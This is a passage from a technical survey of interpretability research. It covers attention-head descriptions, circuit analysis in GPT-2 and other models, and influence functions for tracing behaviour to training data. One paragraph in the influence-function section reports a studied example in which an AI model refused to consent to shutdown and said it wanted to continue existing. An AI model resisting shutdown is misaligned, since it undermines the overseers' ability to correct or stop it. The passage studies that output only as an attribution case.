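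About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Descriptions of features in later layers were less accurate and needed more rules. But the test used only the passages that activated a feature most strongly and random passages that didn't activate it at all, so it has the same weakness as the 91% figure above. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours recall over precision.

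A full description would also be long. With 100 rules for each feature, one head would need about 200,000 rules, and all 144 heads would need nearly 30 million. The rules can be read as words only in the first layer, where each input corresponds to one token. In later layers, they refer to features that themselves need descriptions. The rules also specify when an output feature is active, but not how it affects the model's predictions.

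### Programs that imitate attention

A short program can express a general rule, such as "attend to the token after the last match", that would otherwise take thousands of word pairs to describe. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write a Python program for every head in four models. They gave Claude each head's strongest attention weights on simple children's stories, and it wrote code to predict the attention from the text alone. Claude then revised each program once after seeing where the program did best and worst. This cost about $150 for 1,664 heads.

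They scored a program by how far its attention weights bᵢⱼ overlapped with the real weights aᵢⱼ on new stories:

overlap = Σ min(aᵢⱼ, bᵢⱼ) / Σ max(aᵢⱼ, bᵢⱼ)

Identical weights score 100%. The best program for each head, chosen from the whole collection, scored an average of 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

Attention sinks make these figures less impressive than they seem. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token at every position. A program that always attends to the first token then scores 0.8/1.2, or 67%, while leaving out everything the head does when it isn't idle. For many heads in GPT-2 small, the best-matching program was roughly of this kind.

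The best program for a head was also rarely the one written for it. In GPT-2 small, 96% of heads had a better match among programs written for other heads, and in TinyLlama nearly all did. Matching each head only with programs written for it would lower TinyLlama's average from 74% to about 35%. So Claude often interpreted a head's attention poorly, and much of the success came from searching a large collection of programs for one that fit.

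One advantage of programs over sentences is that researchers can run them inside the model. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads' attention weights with the programs' predictions, starting with the heads the programs matched best, and left the OV circuits in place. Replacing a quarter of the heads this way raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. With programs of the wrong type, replacing only 5 to 10% of heads raised it by more than 1,000%, so the model is sensitive to where these heads attend.

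However, some of the heads hardly mattered. In TinyLlama, zeroing the best-matched heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs, until about a quarter of the heads had been zeroed or replaced. The researchers suspect that most of these heads attend to sinks. The evidence that programs capture something useful therefore comes mainly from the heads replaced later, where programs did less damage than zeroing.

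### Agents that run their own experiments

In all these methods, researchers decide in advance which evidence to give the language model. An interpretability agent is a language model that can also choose and run experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early one, MAIA, which studied components of vision models. It could generate or edit images, measure how a component responded, and use the result to plan the next test. In principle, this should help with misleading top examples, since an agent can look for counterexamples.

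In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to study attention heads and MLP layers. The agent could write prompts, look at attention patterns, patch activations and project internal vectors into the vocabulary. In each round, it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component.

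The researchers ran the agent on six published analyses, including the one of Mary-and-John sentences, and had GPT-5 match the agent's descriptions to the roles that the original researchers had reported. The agent did fairly well, but choosing its own experiments gave it no consistent advantage. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its description in one go, did about as well.

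Its apparent success may also be partly due to the test. Claude showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. Matching is also easy when there are few roles to choose from. One of the six analyses has only two, so a random match would be right half the time.

The published descriptions were not always reliable either. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring against the published label would therefore have penalized an agent that correctly rejected it.

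They propose a test that needs no human labels and instead checks whether components with the same function can replace one another in the model. This would avoid penalising an agent for disagreeing with a doubtful label, but they regard it as only a first step. Two heads could be interchangeable even if their shared description is wrong, so the test seems better suited to checking which heads belong together than what they do.

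## What algorithms do the components carry out together?

Descriptions of single heads leave out how the heads work together. An induction head, for example, can find the right token only because a previous-token head has already labelled that token with the one before it. In very small transformers, researchers can write out every such combination exactly. In larger ones, they have mostly traced the components behind a single task and then looked for the same components in other tasks.

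### Every path through a small model

Elhage and colleagues began with a model that has no layers at all. It looks up the embedding e of the current token and multiplies it by the final matrix U:

logits = U e

This model doesn't move information between positions, so it can predict the next token only from the current one. The best it can do is learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Larger transformers contain the same bigram term because the embedding stays in the residual stream to the end. In those models, the term often covers pairs like "Barack Obama" that general rules of grammar wouldn't predict.

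Adding one attention layer adds one term per head. If i is the current position and j runs over the positions up to i, the logits are

logitsᵢ = U eᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ U (OV)ₕ eⱼ

where aʰᵢⱼ is the attention that head h pays from i to j, and (OV)ₕ is its OV circuit. Each head's term involves an earlier token A, the current token B and a possible next token C. A and B determine the raw attention score, and A determines which C becomes more likely. Elhage and colleagues call the pattern "A ... B C" a skip-trigram. In one of their examples, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" make "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament.

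This description predicts a particular kind of mistake. If one head learns both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", it must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" must make both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head therefore also makes "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely, because it can't match "in" with "mind" only. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models. The description thus accounts for mistakes as well as successes, which is evidence in its favor.

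In a model with two attention layers, the second layer also reads what the first layer wrote. If we hold the attention weights fixed at their values for a given text, every step is linear, and we can multiply out the whole model into a sum of paths from the input tokens to the logits. At each layer, a path either passes through one of the H heads or skips the layer, so a model with L layers has (1 + H)ᴸ paths. With two layers of 12 heads, there are 169:

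| Path | Number |
|---|---|
| Straight from the embedding to the logits | 1 |
| Through one head | 24 |
| Through a head in each layer | 144 |

The 144 longer paths behave like extra heads, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual attention heads. For example, two previous-token heads in sequence carry information forward by two positions.

To test whether the virtual heads mattered, the researchers recorded the attention weights and ran the model again with those weights fixed, but without adding any head's output to the residual stream, so only the direct path remained. They then repeated the run, adding the head outputs saved from the previous one, which brought in the paths through one head. A third run, using the outputs saved from the second, brought in the paths through two. Comparing the losses showed that the virtual heads contributed little. The direct path and the 24 single-head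 paths, especially those through second-layer heads, accounted for most of the reduction in loss.

However, fixing the attention weights hides how the model computed them. The output of an earlier head can enter a later head's value, query or key, which Elhage and colleagues call V-, Q- and K-composition. V-composition produces the virtual heads. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, which allows much more complex behaviour. With 12 heads in the first layer, the query and the key of a second-layer head are each a sum of 13 parts, one from each first-layer head and one directly from the token, so its attention score has another 169 terms. Induction needs only the term in which the query part comes directly from the current token and the key part comes from a previous-token head.

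A model with 12 layers of 12 heads each has 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³, paths to its logits, before expanding the attention scores. Expanding the model into these paths is exact, but produces too many terms for anyone to read. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter more in larger models. If so, researchers could not simply discard the longer paths.

MLP layers are a worse problem because they are not linear. A simple neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones (real neurons often use a smoother version of this). If one head adds 3 to the neuron's input and another subtracts 2, the neuron outputs 1. With the first head alone it would output 3, and with the second alone 0, so its output is not the sum of the two separate results. The expansion works up to a neuron's input, and again from the last MLP layer to the logits. Between those points,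 researchers have to work out what the neurons represent. Elhage and colleagues had little success with this, except for neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

A task circuit covers much less text, but researchers can find one in a complete language model. The best-known is the one Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John sentences, a task they call indirect object identification. A simple algorithm can solve this task by finding all the names, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one that remains.

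Wang and colleagues looked for the parts that implement this algorithm by working backwards from the output. Ordinary activation patching changes what every later component receives from a head. They introduced path patching, which changes it only along chosen connections, so a researcher can test whether a head affects the logits directly or only by changing, say, another head's query. They took the replacement outputs from copies of each sentence that used three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice.

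Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Three of them, the name movers, attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copied what they attended to. To test copying separately, the researchers applied each head's OV circuit to the internal vectors of many names. For each name mover, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

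Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They found that four earlier heads change the name movers' queries. These S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") attend from the last word to the second "John", and pass on which name was repeated and where it first appeared. The researchers separated the effects of name and position by building sentences in which one was right and the other wrong. Both affected the name movers, but position had the larger effect.

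One more step back led to the heads that detect the repetition. The complete circuit has seven classes of head:

| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and signal the same position |
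| S-inhibition heads | The last word | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | The last word | Copy "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | The last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | The last word | Take over copying if the name movers fail |

Induction heads normally predict that a sequence will continue, but in this circuit other heads use their output to locate the first "John". Someone who knew only the standard description of induction heads would not have guessed this. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce the position signal.

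Replacing every head outside the circuit with an average reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" by 0.46 from its normal value of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. A cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the normal value.

The completeness test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the model and checks whether the two still agree. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when an algorithm searched for the most damaging sets, the circuit's lead and the model's lead differed by as much as 3.09 for some of the sets it found. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The explanation therefore leaves out some part of how the model does this task, and this test doesn't show which part.

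Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model avoids names that occur twice, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead gave 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The result is encouraging, though they admit that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis does not cover.

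The circuit explains only part of how GPT-2 small completes these sentences. Because the averages came from sentences with the same grammar, it explains which name the model picks, but not why the model picks a name rather than another word. The researchers also left all the MLP layers running. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some didn't attend to either name.

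### A vocabulary of shared circuits

Explaining one task at a time will not produce a global explanation, because a model can do an unlimited number of tasks. *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) criticizes the fact that circuits often remain isolated experimental results, with no shared formal way to represent what they compute. A global explanation would be much more feasible if models built their circuits from a limited set of reusable parts. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) consider the extent to which models do this a fundamental question in interpretability.

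In *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to compile a "modular circuit vocabulary". Each entry is a small group of connected components with a written description, which researchers can look up when the same group appears in a new task. Their method, ModCirc, has three stages.

First, it finds a circuit for each of several tasks. The researchers turn every task into multiple-choice questions so that the answer is a single token. They use gradients to estimate how much each attention head and neuron affects the answer. To make the estimate more accurate, they measure these gradients at several points between the original and the replacement activation. The ten highest-scoring components in each layer form the circuit.

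Next, ModCirc compares the circuits in pairs and keeps the parts they share. A graph neural network divides each shared part into smaller groups. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it when the components in a group are close together in the model and behave similarly, and when connected groups share information. Finally, a language model writes a description of each group based on the words that activate it most strongly.

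He and colleagues applied this to an 8-billion-parameter medical version of Llama. They built the vocabulary from four medical tasks and tested it on four others, including identifying medications and summarising abstracts. Reusability is the share of tasks whose circuits contain a given group. Consistency is the largest share of tasks on which the group's description keeps the same meaning. Composability measures how much information one group's output carries about the output of the next. The table shows the range of scores across the four test datasets.

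| How the groups were formed | Reusability | Consistency | Composability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModCirc | 0.32–0.37 | 0.26–0.40 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Random groups from the overlaps | 0.17–0.21 | 0.26–0.39 | 0.65–1.00 |
| Clustering within the overlaps | 0.10–0.13 | 0.26–0.39 | 0.75–1.00 |
| Random groups from the circuits | 0.09–0.11 | 0.26–0.37 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Components active on the same texts | 0.05–0.06 | 0.24–0.35 | 0.75–1.00 |

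ModCirc clearly leads only on reusability. Its groups appear in about a third of the circuits, but most groups are still absent from most tasks. Its consistency scores of 0.26 to 0.40 are more worrying, because a group whose description changed on every one of four tasks would score 0.25. Such scores give little reason to expect a description to carry over to a new task. Random groups scored a perfect 1.00 for composability on two datasets, so the measure can't be used to distinguish a meaningful division from an arbitrary one. The reinforcement learning also added little. Leaving it out on one dataset lowered consistency from 0.33 to 0.31 and did not change the other two scores.

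He and colleagues also tested the method on GPT-2 small. They built a vocabulary from four ordinary language tasks, such as classifying news articles, and then applied the method to the Mary-and-John sentences. It recovered 23 of the 25 components they count in the published circuit (Wang and colleagues reported 26). On a second task, forming acronyms from three-word phrases, it recovered 7 of 8 components.

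These seemingly impressive figures are hard to judge because they don't include how many other components ModCirc selected. The method as described keeps ten components per layer, and a layer of GPT-2 small has only 12 heads. If most of the ten were heads, the method would recover most of any circuit even if it chose them at random. But the ten can also include neurons, so the chance level isn't obvious.

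The descriptions are also vague. One group, which contains two name movers and an S-inhibition head, is described as "extracting and assessing contextual relevance". He and colleagues read "extracting" as copying names and "assessing" as removing the repeated one. But the group that copies capital letters in the acronym task has nearly the same description, "extracting contextual relevance". Nobody could derive the three-step algorithm from these phrases without already knowing it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that tasks share components than it is that a shared vocabulary can explain what those components do.

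### One mechanism in several tasks

Researchers have had clearer results when they started from one well-studied mechanism and looked for it elsewhere. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave language models examples of addition with every answer one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. All six models they tested could follow the rule at least some of the time, answering 7 to 3+3, and they improved with more examples. Such sums must be very rare in training data, so the models had to combine ordinary addition with a rule they inferred from the prompt.

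Ye and colleagues used path patching to find three groups of attention heads in Gemma-2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The first group, previous-token heads, acts at each example's answer and attends to the equals sign before it, where the model had presumably prepared the ordinary answer. Ye and colleagues think these heads record the difference between the expected 2 and the actual 3. The second group acts at the last equals sign, where it attends to the earlier answers and carries over the instruction to add one. The third group, in the last two layers, seems to combine the results.

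The first two groups are arranged like the pair of heads behind ordinary induction, but they pass on an operation instead of a token. Ye and colleagues therefore call the second group function induction heads. They replaced the outputs of six of these heads with the outputs those heads gave on a prompt with ordinary sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, while replacing six random heads had little effect. The model gave the ordinary sum every time, so the function induction heads supply only the second step.

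To see what each head contributes, the researchers added its output to the model's internal state on a prompt that just asked it to repeat a number. Nine heads together raised the right answer above the others, but no single head added one. For an input x, one head promoted x + 1, another promoted all digits greater than x, a third suppressed x, and a fourth suppressed x − 1. Someone who summarized each head separately would easily miss that they jointly add one.

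Ye and colleagues then disabled the same six heads on four other tasks: adding two to every sum, answering multiple-choice questions with the letter after the correct one, shifting letters along the alphabet, and adding in base 8. Accuracy fell substantially on all four, and the model tended to do the unmodified task instead. On the multiple-choice and alphabet tasks, the model still got some modified answers right, so other components must also contribute.

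The mechanism had limits in base 8, which has no digits 8 or 9, so 13+35 is 50 rather than 48. If the model first adds in base 10, it then has to adjust one digit, both digits or neither, depending on the sum.

| Adjustment needed | Example | Correct, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60+16 stays 76 | 93 |
| Last digit only | 25+16 changes from 41 to 43 | 14 |
| Both digits | 13+35 changes from 48 to 50 | 16 |

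With the six heads disabled, the model made no adjustments in any of the 300 cases. The heads can evidently shift a digit, but the model mostly fails to apply the shift when the sum requires it. Overall accuracy alone would have hidden this failure, because many sums need no adjustment and the model gets those right.

This is good evidence that a mechanism can serve several tasks, and Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in two Llama models and, less clearly, in Mistral 7B. But all the tasks are artificial, and the second step in each is some kind of shift. The circuit does not fully meet the standards of faithfulness and completeness. Ye and colleagues did not examine the MLP layers, and they do not claim that models handle every function this way. We still don't know how often these heads matter in ordinary text.

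### Three routes that don't start from a task

Any vocabulary built from task circuits will miss mechanisms that the chosen tasks don't use. Three other approaches avoid or at least reduce this problem, but so far they have worked on fairly small models.

| Approach | What it explains | Size of model |
|---|---|---|
| Match predictions to word-sequence statistics | Which simple statistic of the training data resembles each prediction | 160 million parameters |
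| Divide the weights into simple pieces | Which parts of the weights the model needs on each input | 67 million parameters |
| Train a model with few connections | How a specially built model performs simple tasks | Up to tens of millions of non-zero weights |

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, took the first approach and ignored the model's components altogether. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. A simple n-gram rule predicts the next token by looking up what followed the same few tokens in the training data. Nguyen's rules can also drop a token or replace it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", one rule looks up what follows exactly those words, another looks up "the dog", and a third looks up "the", any word, then "dog". In each case, the probability of a next token t is

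R(t) = (times the pattern is followed by t) / (times the pattern is followed by anything)

There are 378 distinct rules that use up to seven tokens of context. Nguyen trained a model on simple children's stories and, for each context, selected the rule whose predictions were closest to the model's. That rule's most likely next token matched the model's 79% of the time. In a similar experiment on Wikipedia, they matched 68% of the time.

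The 79% agreement between n-gram rules and the model's predictions does not show that the rules explain 79% of the model. Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the model's prediction, and with 378 rules to choose from, one may match by chance. He notes that the rules only describe predictions, and that explaining them would require knowing in advance which rule applies. The rules also leave out learning from the prompt, so they can't represent what an induction head does.

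Nguyen trained five models on the same data in different orders. Where the models' predictions agreed, some rule usually came close to them, even if the context was rare in the training data, but the rules tended to fit badly where the models disagreed. So the rules may capture what a model reliably learns from the data, while some of the remaining predictions may depend on chance differences in training. Early in training, rules that use little context describe the model best, and more complex ones gradually replace them.

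Parameter decomposition, the second approach, is closer to path expansion because it starts from the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to divide the weights of their 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces. These pieces come from the model's behaviour on general text, so researchers don't have to pick a task beforehand, such as choosing between two names, as they do with a task circuit. A piece can also span several heads, which would suit a behaviour that heads share, such as adding one. To get an algorithm from the pieces, researchers still have to work out what each one does and how the active ones combine, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly, as it does with paths.

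The third approach changes the model instead of the method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They then removed everything a given task did not need. When sparse and ordinary models had the same overall prediction error, the circuits left in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

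One task was to close a quotation in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to select which kind to write. The circuit is small enough to draw on a page, and it includes MLP neurons, which the Mary-and-John circuit left unexplained.

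Sparse models need far more computation than ordinary models to reach the same performance. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable when the models had more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. A circuit in a sparse model explains how that model works, but an ordinary model might close quotation marks in another way. So far, Gao and colleagues have made only preliminary attempts to connect sparse models to existing ordinary ones.

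## Which training data shaped the model's behaviour?

A circuit describes how a trained model does something, but not why the model learned to do it that way. To explain that, researchers have to trace the behaviour back to the model's training text.

If a model answers that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, a researcher can ask which training examples made that answer more likely. This question is local because it concerns a single output. For a global explanation, the researcher could ask which examples affect a behaviour that recurs across many prompts, such as writing insults or refusing dangerous requests, or which statistical patterns in the corpus explain a general tendency, such as making mistakes about obscure people. Global explanations still rely heavily on methods that researchers developed for single outputs.

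*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contributive attribution, the search for data that shaped the model's behaviour, from corroborative attribution, the search for sources that support what the model wrote. An encyclopedia article can support an answer even if the model didn't learn the answer from it.

### How influence functions work

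The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is leave-one-out retraining: remove the example, train again and compare the two models. This takes a full training run for every example. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model, without retraining. Statisticians devised the technique in the 1970s, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) scaled it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

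Training looks for the weights θ that minimise J, the average loss over N examples. To see how one example z matters, add its loss again with an adjustable weight ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 1/N adds a copy of z to the data, and setting it to −1/N removes z if it was already there. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

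dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Giving z more weight moves the model's weights to reduce the loss on z. They move furthest in directions where the average loss curves gently, because moving there raises the loss on the other examples only slightly.

The last step is to multiply by the gradient of whatever one wants to explain, f:

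influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Grosse and colleagues let f be the log-probability of a particular completion, so a positive influence means that adding z makes the completion more likely. If f is a loss instead, the sign reverses, because a helpful example lowers the loss. It reverses again if the formula describes removing z instead of adding it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) measures how removing an example changes a loss, so a positive score there also marks a helpful example.

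A simple example is fitting a single number to 1, 2, 3 and 6 by squared error. The best fit is the mean, 3. The gradient of the loss on 6 is then 2(3 − 6) = −6, and the second derivative of the average loss is 2, so the influence of 6 on the fit is −(−6)/2 = 3. Removing 6 means setting ε to −1/4, which changes the fit by an estimated −0.75. The estimated new fit is therefore 2.25, while refitting to 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

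| Number removed | Estimated new fit | Actual new fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

The estimate understates how far the fit moves because it keeps the curvature fixed, even though removing a number also removes its share of the curvature. The exact answer, θ(ε) = (3 + 6ε)/(1 + ε), is a curve, and the influence function follows its tangent at ε = 0.

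Every estimated change in the table is three-quarters of the real one, so the estimates rank the numbers correctly, but the error is largest for 6, the most influential number. With a million numbers instead of four, the estimates would be almost exact. A language model trains on far more examples than that, but some of what it learns may depend on very few of them, such as the only two pages that mention an obscure person. Those cases are closer to the one with four numbers, so the estimates are likely to be least accurate for the examples researchers most want to find.

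### Approximating the Hessian

A model with 810 million weights has a Hessian with about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert. Older methods avoid writing it out, but they may need thousands of steps for every output they explain, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. The Hessian of a real network also may not have an inverse, and it can have negative curvature in some directions because training usually stops before reaching a minimum.

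Researchers therefore replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is calculated as if the network's outputs changed linearly with its weights, and it never has negative curvature. Adding λI increases the curvature in every direction by a small positive constant λ, so the sum always has an inverse.

G is as large as H, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it with a method called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC first treats the layers as independent of one another. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, it then computes two fairly small matrices. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. Combining the main directions of variation in these two matrices gives M × P directions for the layer's weights, and EK-FAC measures the curvature along each one separately.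 The inverse is then easy to apply to any gradient v:

(G + λI)⁻¹ v ≈ Q (Λ + λI)⁻¹ Qᵀ v

Qᵀ expresses v in the new directions, the middle term divides each coordinate by its measured curvature plus λ, and Q converts the result back. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores 21 million numbers instead.

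If two directions have the same gradient but curvatures of 10 and 0.1, dividing by the curvature moves the weights a hundred times as far along the second. Comparing the gradients of two texts directly ignores this difference. In an 810-million-parameter model, the texts this comparison ranked highest had no noticeable connection to the output, while those EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with it.

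Computing a gradient for every training text is still necessary, and doing so for the whole corpus would take about as much compute as training the model. One shortcut is to consider only the 10,000 texts that share the most distinctive words with the output, but this misses influential texts that are worded differently from the output. Grosse and colleagues mostly compressed the gradients for many outputs so that all of them fitted in memory, then compared each training text with all of them at once.

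### What Grosse and colleagues found in 2023

The researchers studied four research models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. They computed influence only through the MLP weights, so they would have missed effects that depend on changes to the attention heads.

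In one example, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and wrote that it wanted to continue existing. For the smallest model, all 20 of the most influential texts shared short strings of words with this answer but had little to do with its meaning. One concerned a government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer called Hal is sad to see its crew leave. Another described a man trying to survive in a desert.

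A word problem about selling hair clips gave a similar result. An influential text for the smallest model came from a lawsuit about clips on a lift, while one for the largest worked through a calculation about average numbers of friends. Even the smallest model's influential texts often contained the information needed for simple facts, such as that inflation is often measured with the Consumer Price Index.

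Larger models also generalised more across languages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for each of two outputs, then translated the outputs into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translations. Their influence grew with model size. But in all four models, a training text had much influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion.

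These comparisons are based on a small set of hand-picked outputs, many of which came from an assistant larger than any of the four models. They also concern pretrained models, so they can help explain how a response became possible, but not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another after further training.

The models had evidently learned the responses studied from a great many texts, with influence spread thinly among them. This is perhaps the most important finding for anyone hoping to trace a model's behaviour to a short list of documents. An influence score of 0.1 means that one more copy of a text would make the completion about 11% more likely. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and for the eight outputs whose scores the paper plots, no text reached 1, which would multiply the probability by 2.7. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for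 between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output.

### Do the estimates agree with retraining?

Influence functions have had a poor reputation since 2020, when Basu and colleagues compared them with leave-one-out retraining and called them "fragile". In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed badly in most of the settings tested. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their more basic objection is that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

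Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) gave the main defence of influence functions in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They divided the disagreement with retraining into five parts and measured each. Most of it came from three differences between what influence functions estimate and what retraining does. Retraining starts from random weights, while the estimate starts from the trained ones. The constant λ keeps the weights close to their trained values, which retraining doesn't do. Because training usually stops early, retraining also includes the effects of training for longer. The other two parts, from using a tangent and from solving the equations inexactly, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

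Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question. They call the quantity being estimated the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It comes from minimising

(average change in predictions) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ stands for the trained weights. A particular kind of distance, the Bregman divergence, measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved. In other words, the PBRF describes how the finished model would change if it gave z a little more or less weight while keeping its other predictions, and its weights, much as they were. In the example with four numbers, the two questions coincide if λ is zero, because the mean is an exact minimum. In a large network they can have very different answers.

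This is a good defence of the calculation, but it limits what we can conclude from the result. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF, not against retraining, and they expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. So even if a text full of repeated phrases had a high score, we would not know whether the model would have developed induction heads without it.

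Leave-one-out retraining isn't an ideal standard either. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that its results depend heavily on randomness in training. It can also miss effects that appear only when a group of examples is removed together. With the four numbers, removing 3 alone doesn't change the fit, but removing both 3 and 6 lowers it to 1.5, compared with 2 when only 6 is removed.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on groups of sentences that share a property. They trained pairs of GPT-2-style models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences in one group, such as those containing a negative polarity item (a word like "anymore", which normally needs a negation). They kept the test sentences that only the model trained on the full corpus got right, and checked whether influence functions traced these successes to the sentences missing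 from the other model's data. To isolate the property, they ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect version.

| What the model had learned | Best share of relevant sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are", as in "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and negative polarity items | up to 51% |
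| Matching "himself" or "herself" to the subject | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

Keyword search beat influence functions in one case, scoring perfectly on "himself" and "herself", and matched the best of them on questions. For facts, a sentence counted as relevant only if it named both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. Very few sentences do this for any given fact, so even 26% is far above chance.

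It is hard to say how much of the shortfall is error, because many of the other sentences in the top ten were relevant in a less direct way. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain the models without these indirect examples, so their experiment can't show whether influence functions found real but unexpected causes or only similar text. Retraining takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which also studies grammar, reports using about 5,700 hours of GPU time to validate its attributions this way.

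The choice of method also matters. K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, did best on grammar, and a method called TrackStar did best on facts. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. This could become a problem if developers use attribution to decide which authors to pay.

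### Tracing a behaviour across many prompts

The mathematics of influence functions is the same for a behaviour as for a single output. If f is the average log-probability of insulting replies to a thousand prompts, its gradient is the average of a thousand gradients, so a training text's influence on f is the average of its influences on the replies. In principle, f can be anything measurable about the model, including what a single attention head does. The result is hard to act on because the scores of individual texts don't add up to the effect of removing them all.

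Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a Pythia-160M model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model's perplexity 21% worse.

Scores for whole documents were misleading. Some documents scored highly because they shared common function words with toxic text, and others because of a single odd token in an otherwise harmless passage. Coalson and colleagues corrected for influence on non-toxic prompts and looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens, which made up about 2% of the total. Penalising these tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity on new prompts by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency, in models with up to a billion parameters.

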